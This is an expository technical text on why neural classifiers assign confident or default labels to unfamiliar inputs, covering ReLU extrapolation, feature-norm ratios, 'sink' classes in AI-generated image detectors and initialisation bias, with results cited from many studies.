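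Confidence still separated most of the noise from the digits, because the digits scored even higher. A randomly chosen digit received higher confidence than a randomly chosen Gaussian noise image about 90% of the time, and higher than a uniform one about 99% of the time. But a near tie between constants cannot produce a confidence of 0.91, which with ten classes requires the top logit to exceed the others by about 4.5 if those are all equal. Something in the noise must therefore be raising one logit.

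### Following a ray away from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network becomes certain of its answer if its input is large enough. In such a network, some ReLU units output zero for a given input and are off, while the rest are on. As long as no unit switches, the whole network reduces to one linear formula per class:

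$$z_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

The inputs that share a set of formulas form a region, and there are finitely many regions. Each is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

Now multiply every number in an input $x$ by a scale $\alpha$ and let $\alpha$ grow. The input moves along a ray from the origin. The ray can't leave a convex region and come back later, and it will eventually run out of new regions to enter, so it ends in one region and stays there. From then on the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha s_k + a_k$, where the slope $s_k$ is $v_k \cdot x$. The gap between classes $k$ and $j$ is

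$$\alpha (s_k - s_j) + (a_k - a_j)$$

The constants add a fixed amount to this gap, while the part that comes from the slopes grows without limit, so the classifier picks the class with the steepest slope.

The class with the larger slope wins far from the origin, even if a larger constant lets the other class win near it. If two classes have slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 and equal constants, the first has a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.2\alpha})$ at scale $\alpha$, which is 0.55 at a scale of 1, 0.88 at 10 and above 0.9999 at 50. If the second class's constant is larger by 1, that class wins at a scale of 1 with a probability of 0.69. The two classes tie at a scale of 5, and at 50 the first class again has a probability of about 0.9999.

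The theorem covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, max or average pooling, and a linear last layer before the softmax. It requires that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region. Then, for almost every starting input, the probability of some class tends to 1 as the input is scaled up. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope. If all logits are divided by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, the input only has to be scaled further to reach the same confidence.

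Hein and colleagues consider the condition on $v_k$ very weak and say it would hardly ever fail unless the output were constant anyway. The output is constant, for example, if every unit in the last hidden layer is off in the final region. All the $v_k$ are then zero, and the output consists of the last layer's bias terms, however far the ray goes.

Some classifiers become uncertain far from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved this for radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bump-shaped functions centred on training points. Far from all the training points, these functions approach zero, so the logits do too and the classes become equally probable.

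The theorem doesn't predict a dominant class, because the steepest slope depends on the direction of the ray. Inputs that share a direction could still share a label. Two independent images of uniform noise, with pixel values between 0 and 1, have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, because both have the same average brightness. One class could easily have the steepest slope for nearly all such images. (Subtracting the average training picture first, as many classifiers do, removes most of the shared part.)

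### Images have a limited range

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image can't be scaled without limit. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images for this reason, and they tested how much of the effect remains. They scaled 10,000 images of uniform noise until each network reached 99.9% confidence. They then clipped the scaled images back to the valid range and counted how many the network still classified with more than 95% confidence. The table also gives the average confidence on ordinary test images and on smoother noise, which they made by blurring uniform noise and shuffled training images, then restoring the contrast. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

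| Training data | Confidence, test pictures | Confidence, smooth noise | Median scale needed | Above 95% after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99 | 0.46 | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 0.98 | 0.72 | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The clipped images are valid, but they closely resemble one another. Clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values to 1 at a scale of 8.1, and about 96% at 28.1, which leaves the images nearly white with dark specks. They therefore probably share a label, although Hein and colleagues didn't report the labels.

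The smooth noise is better evidence about ordinary images because it needed no scaling. On CIFAR-10 it received a confidence of 0.83, which is lower than for real pictures but far above the 0.1 of the optimal constant solution (OCS). Menn and colleagues found that noise on CIFAR-10 almost always received the same label. This could therefore come from either a tiny advantage in the constants or a strong response to noise, and label counts alone can't distinguish the two.

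Hein and colleagues also altered each noise image to raise the classifier's confidence as far as possible, changing no pixel by more than 0.3. The average confidence reached 1.000 on all four datasets, and the altered images still did not visibly resemble the training pictures.

### Short features and long ones

The shrinking features in the previous section are compatible with the theorem's growing logits because "far from the training data" means something different in each case. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) points out that Hein and colleagues move away from the data by scaling up an input's values, whereas most experiments use unfamiliar pictures with ordinary pixel values. The theorems of Kang and colleagues also limit the length of the input.

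Leaving the bias terms aside, Pearce and colleagues write each logit as

$$z_k = \|w_k\| \, \|h\| \cos\theta_k$$

where $\|h\|$ is the length of the feature vector and $\theta_k$ is its angle to the weights of class $k$. Making the features longer stretches every gap between logits, and making them shorter brings the probabilities closer together. In the three-class example of the previous section, features that point exactly at class 1 give it a probability above 0.999 at a length of 6, about 0.69 at a length of 1 and 0.37 at 0.1.

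The direction of the features also affects confidence. Features of length 6 that point halfway between classes 1 and 2 have logits of about 3, 3 and −6, so neither class gets a probability above about 0.5. In the networks that Pearce and colleagues trained, unfamiliar pictures tended to produce features that were shorter and less aligned with any one class. They explain this much as Kang and colleagues do, by arguing that a deep network acts as a filter for the patterns that distinguish the training classes.

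In one set of experiments, when confidence failed to identify pictures as unfamiliar, the failures were due less to extrapolation than to overlap, where the pictures produced features like those of the training data. A confident label on an unknown object may therefore just reflect its resemblance to a known class.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) accepts both results and proposes that they apply in different settings. According to the paper, networks converge to a constant when they have softmax outputs, normalisation layers and high-dimensional inputs, and diverge when they predict an unbounded number from a few inputs without normalisation.

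In their own examples, which are of the second kind, they trained small networks to compute $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3 and then tested them outside that range. Beyond the edge of the range, a ReLU network continues roughly in a straight line, so it predicts about 27 at $x = 6$, where the right answer is 36. Networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, also grew without limit in both directions in 14 of 15 cases. In the remaining case, all the input weights were positive, so for very negative $x$ every unit switched off and the output returned to the final bias term. Networks of the same design can therefore grow without limit or fall back to a constant, depending on the weights they learned.

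Rocha and colleagues' conditions for convergence are not sufficient for a classifier. They correctly argue that softmax probabilities can't diverge, but the logits can, and then the probabilities go to 1 and 0 rather than to the training frequencies. High dimension doesn't prevent this. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and Hein and colleagues still reached 99.9% confidence at a median scale of 8.1.

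Only some forms of normalisation help. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, who introduced the extra-class method PreLoad in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2024), note that layer normalisation keeps the logits bounded however large the input is, whereas batch normalisation is only guaranteed to bound the logits of the training set. Even bounded logits can be far enough apart to produce high confidence. With two classes, a gap of 5 gives a confidence of 0.993. Whether the constants decide the label depends on the features that a particular input produces, and those have to be measured.

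### Exceptions in the experiments of Kang and colleagues

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which unfamiliar inputs moved away from the OCS. In one, they altered MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's loss. The altered digits were easy to distinguish from the originals, so their OOD score was higher, but the network's outputs on them were further from the OCS than on ordinary digits. Their feature vectors were also longer in every layer. Kang and colleagues suggest the optimisation aligns the features better with the weights. If so, an attacker can remove the poor alignment that normally makes unfamiliar features shrink.

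The other case, which involves no attacker, is the network trained to estimate age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces had moved its outputs toward the OCS, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, moved them away, and more noise moved them further. In one internal layer, blur shortened the feature vectors while impulse noise lengthened them. The noise also raised the estimated ages. Kang and colleagues are not sure why, but they suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

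The explanation is plausible but untested. One test would be to train the same network on the same faces to predict something that has little to do with skin texture. If impulse noise still made the feature vectors longer, wrinkles would not be the reason.

This network predicts a number, so the result is not direct evidence about labels. But a classifier that sorted faces into age groups could well behave similarly. If so, impulse noise would push most faces into the older groups. This would create a dominant class because the noise resembles the evidence for that class, and the bias terms would have little effect. Blur might produce a different dominant class in the same network.

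### Telling the two cases apart

To find out which case applies, run a family of OOD inputs and an ordinary test set through the network, and record the length of the last-layer features and the top probability for each input. The comparison of lengths can be expressed as a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{average } \|h\| \text{ on OOD inputs}}{\text{average } \|h\| \text{ on in-distribution inputs}}$$

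Researchers on OOD detection already use versions of this ratio with the in-distribution figure in the numerator. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) uses one, called NormRatio, to choose which part of a network to measure, and *T2FNorm* (2023) calls its version the separability ratio. The interpretations below are inferences from the evidence above, and no study has tested them against counts of predicted labels.

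| Feature length on OOD inputs | Top probability | Likely source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Much shorter ($R$ well below 1) | Near that of the OCS | The constants |
| Similar ($R$ near 1) | High | Features shared with a known class |
| Longer ($R$ above 1) | High | Extrapolation, or a corruption that imitates a class |
| Similar or longer | Low | Conflicting evidence for several classes |

The top probability should be compared with the OCS's top probability rather than with a uniform guess. When one class dominates the training data, the OCS is itself confident, so high confidence on an input whose feature vector has a very small norm still suggests that the model's constants are determining the prediction.

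The ratio is least reliable for large pretrained models. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied 44 ImageNet models and found that OOD features are not always shorter, since unfamiliar pictures produced longer features than familiar ones in some off-the-shelf models. Feature length also varied strongly between and within classes, so an average over the whole test set can mislead, and comparing each OOD input with test pictures that received the same label is safer. However, Müller and Hein found that black or single-colour images often produce short features because they contain so little variation. A covered camera lens produces almost exactly such images, so the constants may well decide their label even in a modern network.

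A more direct check is to split the gap between the two highest logits into its parts:

$$z_k - z_j = (w_k - w_j)\cdot h + (b_k - b_j)$$

In the three-class example, class 2 led class 1 by 0.05 for features (0.02, 0), with +0.08 coming from the bias terms and −0.03 from the features. For features (6, 0), class 1 leads class 2 by 8.92, with +9 coming from the features and −0.08 from the bias terms. This split counts only the last layer's bias terms. The effect of earlier layers' bias terms is included in $h$, and measuring it requires setting the signal to zero at an earlier layer, as Kang and colleagues did.

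## How one class comes to collect whatever lacks the other's evidence

In the earlier examples, the constants that decided the label left the classes nearly tied, so confidence was low. Constants can also produce a confident label if a network recognises some classes by their features and learns to assign the one remaining class whenever those features are missing. The network then also assigns that class, called a sink class, to unfamiliar inputs that lack the features.

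The best-studied examples are detectors of AI-generated images, which classify pictures as real or fake. Developers usually train a detector on real photographs and the output of one image generator. Generators tend to leave faint traces in their output, such as a regular grid in the fine detail, and a detector can do very well in training by detecting only those traces.

### A classifier with one feature

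Let $t$ be the strength of the trace in a picture, with $t = 0$ for photographs and $t = 1$ for the training fakes. The classifier computes a score

$$s = wt - \theta$$

and labels the picture fake if $s$ is above zero. The probability of "fake" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. With $w = 10$ and $\theta = 5$, training fakes score 5 and photographs score −5, so the classifier gives every training picture the right label with a probability of 0.993. The loss is only 0.007, which leaves almost nothing to gain from learning what photographs look like.

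A new generator that leaves a different trace produces pictures with $t = 0$. They score −5, and the classifier gives them a 0.993 probability of being real. Television static gets the same score if it doesn't contain the trace. Every input with $t = 0$ scores $-\theta$ and so gets the same label.

This default is far from the optimal constant solution (OCS), which is 0.5 when half the training pictures are fake. They differ because half the training pictures have zero evidence, so training directly sets the output for that case.

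A classifier could also use a feature that photographs have and the training fakes lack, in which case "fake" would be the sink. Either solution fits the training labels, and which one a network learns probably depends on which feature is easier to find.

### Detectors that label new fakes as real

Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) introduced the idea of the sink class in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*. Other researchers had trained a ResNet-50 detector on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 pictures from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). Ojha, Li and Lee tested it on other GANs and on newer types of generator, including diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step. The table gives the percentage of each class that the detector labelled correctly.

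| Generator | Type | Photographs | Fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | GAN | 98.64 | 62.91 |
| GauGAN | GAN | 99.40 | 59.10 |
| LDM | diffusion | 99.61 | 3.05 |
| Guided | diffusion | 99.14 | 4.67 |
| DALL-E (open version) | autoregressive | 99.61 | 4.90 |

For the last three generators, overall accuracy is about 52%, near chance, because the detector labels nearly everything real. On the LDM fakes alone, the dominance share is 0.97.

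To find out why, Ojha and colleagues compared the frequency spectra of pictures from several sources, since spectra reveal repeating patterns. CycleGAN and StarGAN pictures had a distinct grid-like pattern, while pictures from diffusion models, like photographs, lacked it. They also trained a second detector on the spectra of CycleGAN pictures. It caught all the fakes from CycleGAN and StarGAN but at most 3.9% of those from any other generator, much as the one-feature classifier would. Nobody tested the cause directly by adding the grid to photographs to see if the label changed.

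Changing the network didn't help. When Ojha and colleagues trained CLIP, a large vision model, on the same task, it caught only 3.91% of the LDM fakes. Adding LDM pictures to the training data improved detection of LDM fakes, but detection of fakes from other unseen generators stayed poor. The real class doesn't always collect unfamiliar fakes, though. Two detectors that judged small patches of each picture caught about 74% of the LDM fakes, but they also mislabelled 15% and 21% of the photographs.

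### Moving the threshold

The detector may respond to new fakes, but too weakly to cross its threshold. In the one-feature classifier, a fake with $t = 0.3$ scores −2 and gets the label "real", although it contains more of the trace than any photograph. Lowering $\theta$ to 1.5 would fix this. If the fakes have $t = 0$, no threshold can separate them from the photographs, because both get the same score.

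Ojha and colleagues used the correct labels to find the ResNet-50's best threshold for each test set. This raised average accuracy over all the generators from 64.73% to 76.26%. On LDM, the detector now caught 74.6% of the fakes, but its accuracy on photographs fell from 99.61% to 51.71%, so the scores of the two classes must overlap heavily.

Other detectors benefit much more from a change of threshold. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, added one constant, estimated from 100 labelled test images, to a detector's logit. On the GenImage benchmark, this raised the accuracy of RINE, a detector built on CLIP features, from 81.78% to 97.94%. A detector of the design that Ojha and colleagues had examined improved only from 69.37% to 74.41%. RINE's logit apparently already contained evidence about the new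 fakes, but its threshold was in the wrong place to use it.

That evidence can also be almost absent. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud et al., 2026) tested an off-the-shelf RINE on high-quality fakes that closely matched real photographs in content. RINE scored a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen photograph only about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change that figure.

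### Features learned for another purpose

To remedy this, Ojha and colleagues used features from a network that had never been trained to separate real from fake. They chose CLIP, which had been trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and didn't train it further. Their detector stores the CLIP features of photographs and ProGAN fakes, finds the nine stored pictures most similar to a new one, and takes the majority label. Both labels depend on resemblance to stored pictures, so the detector doesn't assign either one merely because a trace is missing.

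This detector caught 90.2% of the LDM fakes and had an average accuracy of 84.25% across all generators, compared with 76.26% for the ResNet-50 with ideal thresholds. It was worse on photographs, labelling 92.56% correctly on average, while the ResNet-50 labelled 99.50% correctly at its ordinary threshold. It still missed about half of the fakes from the guided diffusion model.

A sink class reappears when the fakes are harder to detect. *SimLBR* (Dhakal, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) cites results on Chameleon, a set of AI-generated images that people had mistaken for photographs. A detector based on unchanged CLIP features caught only 3.18% of these fakes when trained on ProGAN images. When trained on Stable Diffusion images, it caught 74.97% of the fakes but labelled only 41.09% of the photographs correctly, so changing the training fakes reversed the bias. Newer detectors also have the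 original bias. *Redefining Generalization in Visual Domains* (2025) reports that one of them, AIDE, labelled 99.93% of Chameleon's photographs correctly but only 6.1% of its fakes.

### Counting only evidence of fakeness

*Stay-Positive* (Rajan and Lee, 2025) keeps "real" as the default and argues that a detector should ignore all evidence of realness, because such evidence is often accidental. For example, many of the photographs in a common training set were WEBP-compressed, while the fakes were not. Detectors learned to associate WEBP artifacts with photographs, so compressing a fake this way made them rate it as more real.

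In the detectors they studied, the features $h_i$ that reach the last layer are never negative, so the score splits into two parts and a constant:

$$s = \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i h_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i h_i + b$$

The first sum is evidence that a picture is fake, and the second is evidence that it is real. Rajan and Lee froze the earlier layers and retrained the last one, setting any negative weight to zero after each step. The score then can't fall below $b$, the score of a picture with no active features.

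They applied this to a detector trained on LDM fakes. The first two rows below give average precision, which measures how well the scores rank fakes above photographs and is 100 for a perfect ranking. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't directly measure which labels the detector assigns. The last row gives accuracy at a fixed threshold.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX, a newer generator (average precision) | 57.25 | 99.33 |
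| Photographs with AI repainting, 50% level (average precision) | 6.13 | 97.48 |
| VQDM, another generator (accuracy, %) | 80.86 | 98.97 |

The repainting test compared 300 altered pictures with 6,000 photographs, so a random ranking would have scored about 5. The original detector was therefore close to chance, presumably because the evidence of realness in the untouched part of each picture outweighed the traces in the repainted part.

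This applies to generators related to the one in the training data. The classifier should still assign outputs from a generator with entirely different traces to the sink class, and Rajan and Lee don't claim otherwise.

Retraining the last layer may not remove all evidence of realness either. Suppose a feature $a$ is 1 for pictures with WEBP artifacts and 0 for others. An earlier layer can compute $\max(0, 1 - a)$, which is 1 when the artifacts are missing, and a positive weight on this new feature would count their absence as evidence of fakeness. Rajan and Lee offer this as a hypothesis, which would explain why their detector remained more sensitive to WEBP compression than one trained without the compressed photographs. It also means we can't tell from the signs of the last layer's weights which class is the sink.

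### Making "fake" the sink

Dhakal and colleagues take the opposite approach. They want a tight boundary around photographs, with everything outside it labelled fake, because new generators keep appearing while photographs change little. *Beyond Artifacts* (2025) similarly argues that the physics of cameras keeps the distribution of photographs stable.

Dhakal and colleagues tried learning from photographs alone with a one-class support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary around a single class. It did much worse than their own detector. They explain that good fakes have features very close to those of photographs.

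Their method, SimLBR, therefore uses fakes as a guide. It takes the features $L^R$ of a photograph and $L^F$ of a fake from DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network, and mixes them:

$$L = \alpha L^R + (1 - \alpha) L^F$$

The value of $\alpha$ varies randomly between 0.5 and 0.8, so at least half of the mixture comes from the photograph. A small network then learns to label the mixtures as fake and unmixed photographs as real.

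For the one-feature classifier, the mixtures have trace strengths between 0.2 and 0.5 instead of 1. This moves the boundary between real and fake from about 0.5 to about 0.1, so the classifier detects much fainter traces, but it still labels a fake with no trace "real". Mixing makes "fake" a true sink only if the network also learns features that photographs share and other pictures lack. Mixing encourages this by making the trace harder to use, but doesn't guarantee it.

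The table compares SimLBR with the same network trained without mixing. Each pair gives the percentage of fakes and then of photographs labelled correctly.

| Training fakes | Test set | Without mixing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | Chameleon | 7.24 / 99.03 | 75.80 / 90.74 |
| ProGAN | AIGC | 54.07 / 99.33 | 82.07 / 93.97 |
| Stable Diffusion | Chameleon | 89.03 / 86.86 | 92.96 / 80.06 |
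| Stable Diffusion | GenImage | 85.80 / 97.81 | 93.89 / 95.05 |
| DiffusionSat | satellite images | 48.28 / 99.52 | 78.87 / 99.29 |

The first row shows a large shift away from the "real" sink, but the shift depends on the features. With DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, mixing raised the share of Chameleon fakes that the ProGAN-trained network caught only from 0.64% to 4.13%. These tests also contain only photographs and generated pictures, so it is a conjecture that SimLBR would label noise or a fogged frame as fake.

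### What happens to unfamiliar photographs

A detector with "fake" as its sink will make more errors on real photographs that look unusual. In all five rows of the table, mixing lowered the percentage of photographs labelled correctly. With Stable Diffusion training, the loss on Chameleon's photographs outweighed the gain on its fakes, so overall accuracy fell from 87.79% to 85.57%.

When fakes are rare, wrongly flagged photographs can outnumber the fakes caught. Suppose 10 of 1,000 uploaded pictures are fake and the detector performs as in the first row. With mixing, it catches about 8 of the fakes and wrongly flags about 92 photographs. Without mixing, it catches about one fake and wrongly flags about 10 photographs. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed fake does compared with a wrongly flagged photograph.

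*Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) shows genuine pictures that its detector scored as fake, including an impressionist painting of a cat and a soft, low-resolution photograph of a bear. The detector measures how unusual small patches look compared with clean photographs, so brushstrokes and blur raise the score. *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025) reports slightly lower accuracy on real images for a similar reason. Its method draws a boundary around real images that excludes atypical ones.

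*RealStats* (2026) uses only real images as a reference and calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the picture were real. A user who flags every image with a p-value below 0.05 can expect to flag about one in twenty ordinary photographs. The rate could be much higher for kinds of photograph that are missing from the reference set.

Everyday processing can also make a photograph unfamiliar. Gushchin and colleagues applied 35 kinds of alteration, including blur and several forms of compression, to real and generated pictures, then asked vision-language models to judge them without special training. Under every group of alterations, the models labelled more photographs fake and missed fewer fakes. This would be expected if "fake" were the sink, but the experiment didn't test the cause. Conventional detectors generally made both kinds of error more often. Strong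 JPEG compression reduced SimLBR's average accuracy from 88.40% to 73.48%, but Dhakal and colleagues don't say how much of the drop came from photographs.

When a detector labels images "real" by default, it will label an unfamiliar photograph correctly only if nothing in the photograph resembles the traces a generator leaves. Rajan and Lee found that enlarging real photographs raised their detector's probability of "fake". They also retrained a GAN detector and tested it on two sets whose "real" pictures were frames from a video game. Accuracy fell from above 99.8% to 86.75% on both. The detector still ranked fakes above game frames almost perfectly, so the errors were probably all on the frames, which would mean it labelled about 26% of them fake.

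### More than two classes

The same logic applies to more than two classes when one of them has no evidence of its own. Imagine a network that classifies pictures as photographs or as the output of one of three generators. Each generator's logit is $10t_k - 5$, where $t_k$ is the strength of its trace, and the logit for "photograph" is fixed at 0. A picture from a fourth generator, with none of the three traces, has logits of −5, −5, −5 and 0, so the network labels it a photograph with a probability of 0.98. A class such as "other" or "no defect" could collect unfamiliar inputs in the same way. This is an inference from the two-class case, and none of the studies above tested it.

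Whether ordinary object classifiers have sink classes is less clear. The network that labelled noise as cat but most horses as dog may have learned evidence for dogs and treated cat as the remainder. That is a conjecture, and a small advantage for cat in the constants would produce similar labels. Confidence could help distinguish the two explanations, because a network with a sink should be confident when the features are zero, while one with only a small advantage in its constants should not. When Kang and colleagues removed the signal at a late layer of a network with balanced classes, the output was close to the OCS, which is evidence against a strong sink in that network.

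Ojha and colleagues' ResNet-50, their retrained CLIP and their frequency-based detector all defaulted to "real", despite large differences in design. But the object classifiers that Menn and colleagues tested on noise favoured different classes, even when they shared the same training data. If a sink class were responsible, one would expect these classifiers to agree more, unless each had happened to learn a different class as its sink.

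## Why the dominant class changes between training runs

Menn and colleagues tested one network of each design, so the differences in favoured class could come from the architecture or from the random numbers that set the initial weights and the order of the training pictures. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2024) showed that random initial weights can make an untrained network give nearly every picture the same label, an effect they call initial guessing bias.

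### The favoured class of an untrained network

Francazi and colleagues measure the bias with $G_c$, the fraction of a dataset that an untrained network assigns to class $c$. In one experiment they ran the dogs and cats from CIFAR-10 through a small convolutional network with many random initialisations. One version used tanh, an activation function that gives negative outputs as readily as positive ones, and average pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring features with their average. It usually labelled about half the pictures dog. The other used ReLU and max pooling, which keeps only the largest feature in each group, and usually labelled either all the pictures dog or none of them.

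A network with random weights can favor one class even when all its bias terms are zero, as they are in the theoretical analysis. This happens because ReLU features are never negative, so their averages over a dataset are above zero. Suppose the last hidden layer has four features, each with an average of 0.4. The random weights are 0.5, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 for dog, and −0.4, 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2 for cat. The average logit is then 0.28 for dog and −0.16 for cat, so dog starts 0.44 ahead. If individual pictures change the gap by only about 0.1, the network labels nearly all of them dog. A new draw of the weights could put cat ahead instead.

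Theorem 4.1 makes this precise for very wide, fully connected networks with random inputs. Once the weights are fixed, each class's output follows a bell curve over the dataset. The curves all have the same width, but each has its own centre, which depends on the random weights. Francazi and colleagues measure the bias by the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{variance of the centres over initialisations}}{\text{variance of an output over inputs}}$$

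For two classes, their results imply that $G_0 = \Phi(\sqrt{\gamma}\,Z)$, where $Z$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution once per initialisation and $\Phi$ is that distribution's cumulative distribution function. The table shows how often one class gets more than 90% of the inputs, calculated from this formula.

| $\gamma$ | Initialisations in which one class gets over 90% |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost none |
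| 0.47 | 6% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 100 | 90% |

The value 0.47 is for a single hidden ReLU layer. If a feature has standard deviation $s$ before ReLU, its mean afterwards is $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and its mean square is $s^2/2$, so $\gamma = 1/(\pi - 1)$.

For a network with one hidden layer, Francazi and colleagues proved that the bias appears exactly when the hidden features have nonzero averages after activation and pooling. With inputs centred on zero, tanh therefore produces no bias, and shifting ReLU downward can remove the bias it causes. Max pooling increases the bias, especially with larger groups. Adding an offset to the inputs also increases it, so pixel values between 0 and 1 can cause a bias that centred values would not. Adding layers amplifies an existing bias but can't create one.

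Real images tend to make the bias stronger than random inputs do, because they resemble one another. The bias also appears when developers put one or more untrained final layers on a pretrained network. Francazi and colleagues found it in EfficientNetV2, a pretrained image network, and it was stronger when there were more untrained layers.

### Training removes the bias on familiar inputs

A network can't stay this biased and still be accurate on balanced data. With $N_C$ equally common classes,

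$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - \Big(\max_c G_c - \frac{1}{N_C}\Big)$$

If a network labels 90 pictures "dog" in a set of 50 dogs and 50 cats, at least 40 of those labels are wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 60%. By the same reasoning, a network that is 95% accurate on this set can't give either label to more than 55 pictures.

Training therefore has to remove the bias, and this takes longer when the bias is stronger. Francazi and colleagues showed this with an MLP-Mixer, an image network made of fully connected layers. They kept the architecture the same and varied the bias by changing how the inputs were standardised.

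The position of the normalisation layers also affects the starting point. Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Where You Place the Norm Matters* that both batch and layer normalisation lead to nearly balanced initial predictions when they come after ReLU. Batch normalisation does this by subtracting each feature's average over a batch of inputs, because that average creates the bias. When normalisation comes first, ReLU makes the averages positive again. Batch normalisation before ReLU still stops the bias from growing with depth, but layer normalisation before ReLU does not.

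In a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, moving batch normalisation from its usual place before ReLU to after ReLU sped up training and made the share of images assigned to the most-predicted class fall sooner. Test accuracy still differed between the two networks after their training curves had met, which suggests that the starting point can have lasting effects. The measurements used CIFAR-10 images, so they don't show which class either network would assign to noise.

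Some loss functions fail to remove the initial bias toward one class even on familiar images. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with three losses. Before training, one class had an average probability close to 1. Cross-entropy has its steepest gradients when the correct label has a low probability $p$, so it corrected the imbalance quickly. Blurry loss, $-p^{0.7}\ln p$, gives such examples less weight because their labels may be wrong, and it corrected the imbalance more slowly.

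The third loss, piecewise-zero, ignores every example whose correct label has a probability of 0.1 or less, and 0.1 is the probability that an even guess gives each class in a ten-class network. The average probabilities moved toward 0.1 during the first epoch, but then the favoured class's probability rose again. Accuracy stayed perfect on that class and poor on the others.

It is unclear why the favoured class fell at first, since this loss can only push the probability of a correct label up. Batch normalisation's running averages may still have been settling, which would change the outputs on validation pictures even without useful learning. If so, some of the extreme initial bias might have come from how the untrained network was evaluated.

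### Does the bias survive on unfamiliar inputs?

The accuracy bound depends on inputs having correct labels, and noise inputs have no correct label. A network can be 95% accurate on dogs and cats and still label all noise "dog", because noise inputs don't contribute to the training loss.

The training rule for the last layer shows how an initial preference could survive. With cross-entropy, a training picture with features $h$ changes the weights of class $k$ by

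$$\Delta w_k = \eta\,(y_k - p_k)\,h$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Every change is a multiple of a training picture's features. If an OOD input has features perpendicular to all of these, the last layer still applies its initial random weights to it. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, erodes them only gradually. With a constant learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, about 61% of their size would remain after 50,000 steps.

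This argument is exact only if some directions receive no training. A last layer with 64 features, trained on 50,000 pictures, probably has no such directions, although some may receive very little training. The earlier layers also change during training, so the same noise image produces different features at the end than at the start.

Training could reverse the initial preference. In the four-feature example, dog started 0.44 ahead because of the average features. Training could cancel this lead by giving cat a bias term 0.44 higher than dog's. An input that activated none of the features would then be labelled cat, even though the network initially labelled almost everything dog. A much smaller difference in bias would be enough, since the trained constants are nearly tied. A proper test would therefore involve training many networks and checking whether the initially favoured class becomes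 the final dominant class more or less often than chance.

No study appears to have tested whether the bias survives training in a classifier given OOD inputs, so this remains a hypothesis. Pellegrino and colleagues write that the bias persists in subtle ways after training, but they measured it only on CIFAR-10 validation images.

The closest evidence comes from language models, which predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave untrained models sequences of random tokens, roughly the text equivalent of noise. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, the most frequent prediction was token 23062 with one random seed and token 20694 with another. At the longest sequence length, these tokens received 6.35% and 10.20% of the predictions, compared with about 0.002% if predictions were spread evenly. Each seed's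 most frequent prediction was the same at all three sequence lengths.

The effect was much weaker in a small LLaMA-2-style model, where no token received more than 0.09%. In a small GPT-2-style model, the dominant token for one seed changed with sequence length, so an untrained network can have different dominant tokens for different kinds of input.

Li and colleagues report that these biases persist through training, and use them as a fingerprint to distinguish trained models that differ only in their initial seed. That supports the hypothesis, but a fingerprint can work with faint statistical traces, even if the token that was most frequent at the start no longer is.

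### Equal accuracy, opposite labels

Even if no trace of the initial bias remains, two runs can learn different rules that work equally well on familiar data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) uses the term underspecification for cases where several models are equally accurate on familiar data but differ in other ways, such as in their behaviour on OOD inputs. If birds always appear in front of trees and cars in front of buildings, one network can learn to recognise the objects and another the backgrounds. Both will be accurate on familiar images, but the first will classify a bird in front of a building as a bird and the second will classify it as a car. D'Amour and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that changing only the random seed can make OOD performance vary widely.

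However, different seeds don't always reveal the problem. Teney and colleagues note that different initialisations may still produce similar models, so they add a penalty that forces the models to respond to different features. A few retrained networks may share a dominant class because the training procedure tends to find the same solution, even though other solutions would fit the data just as well.

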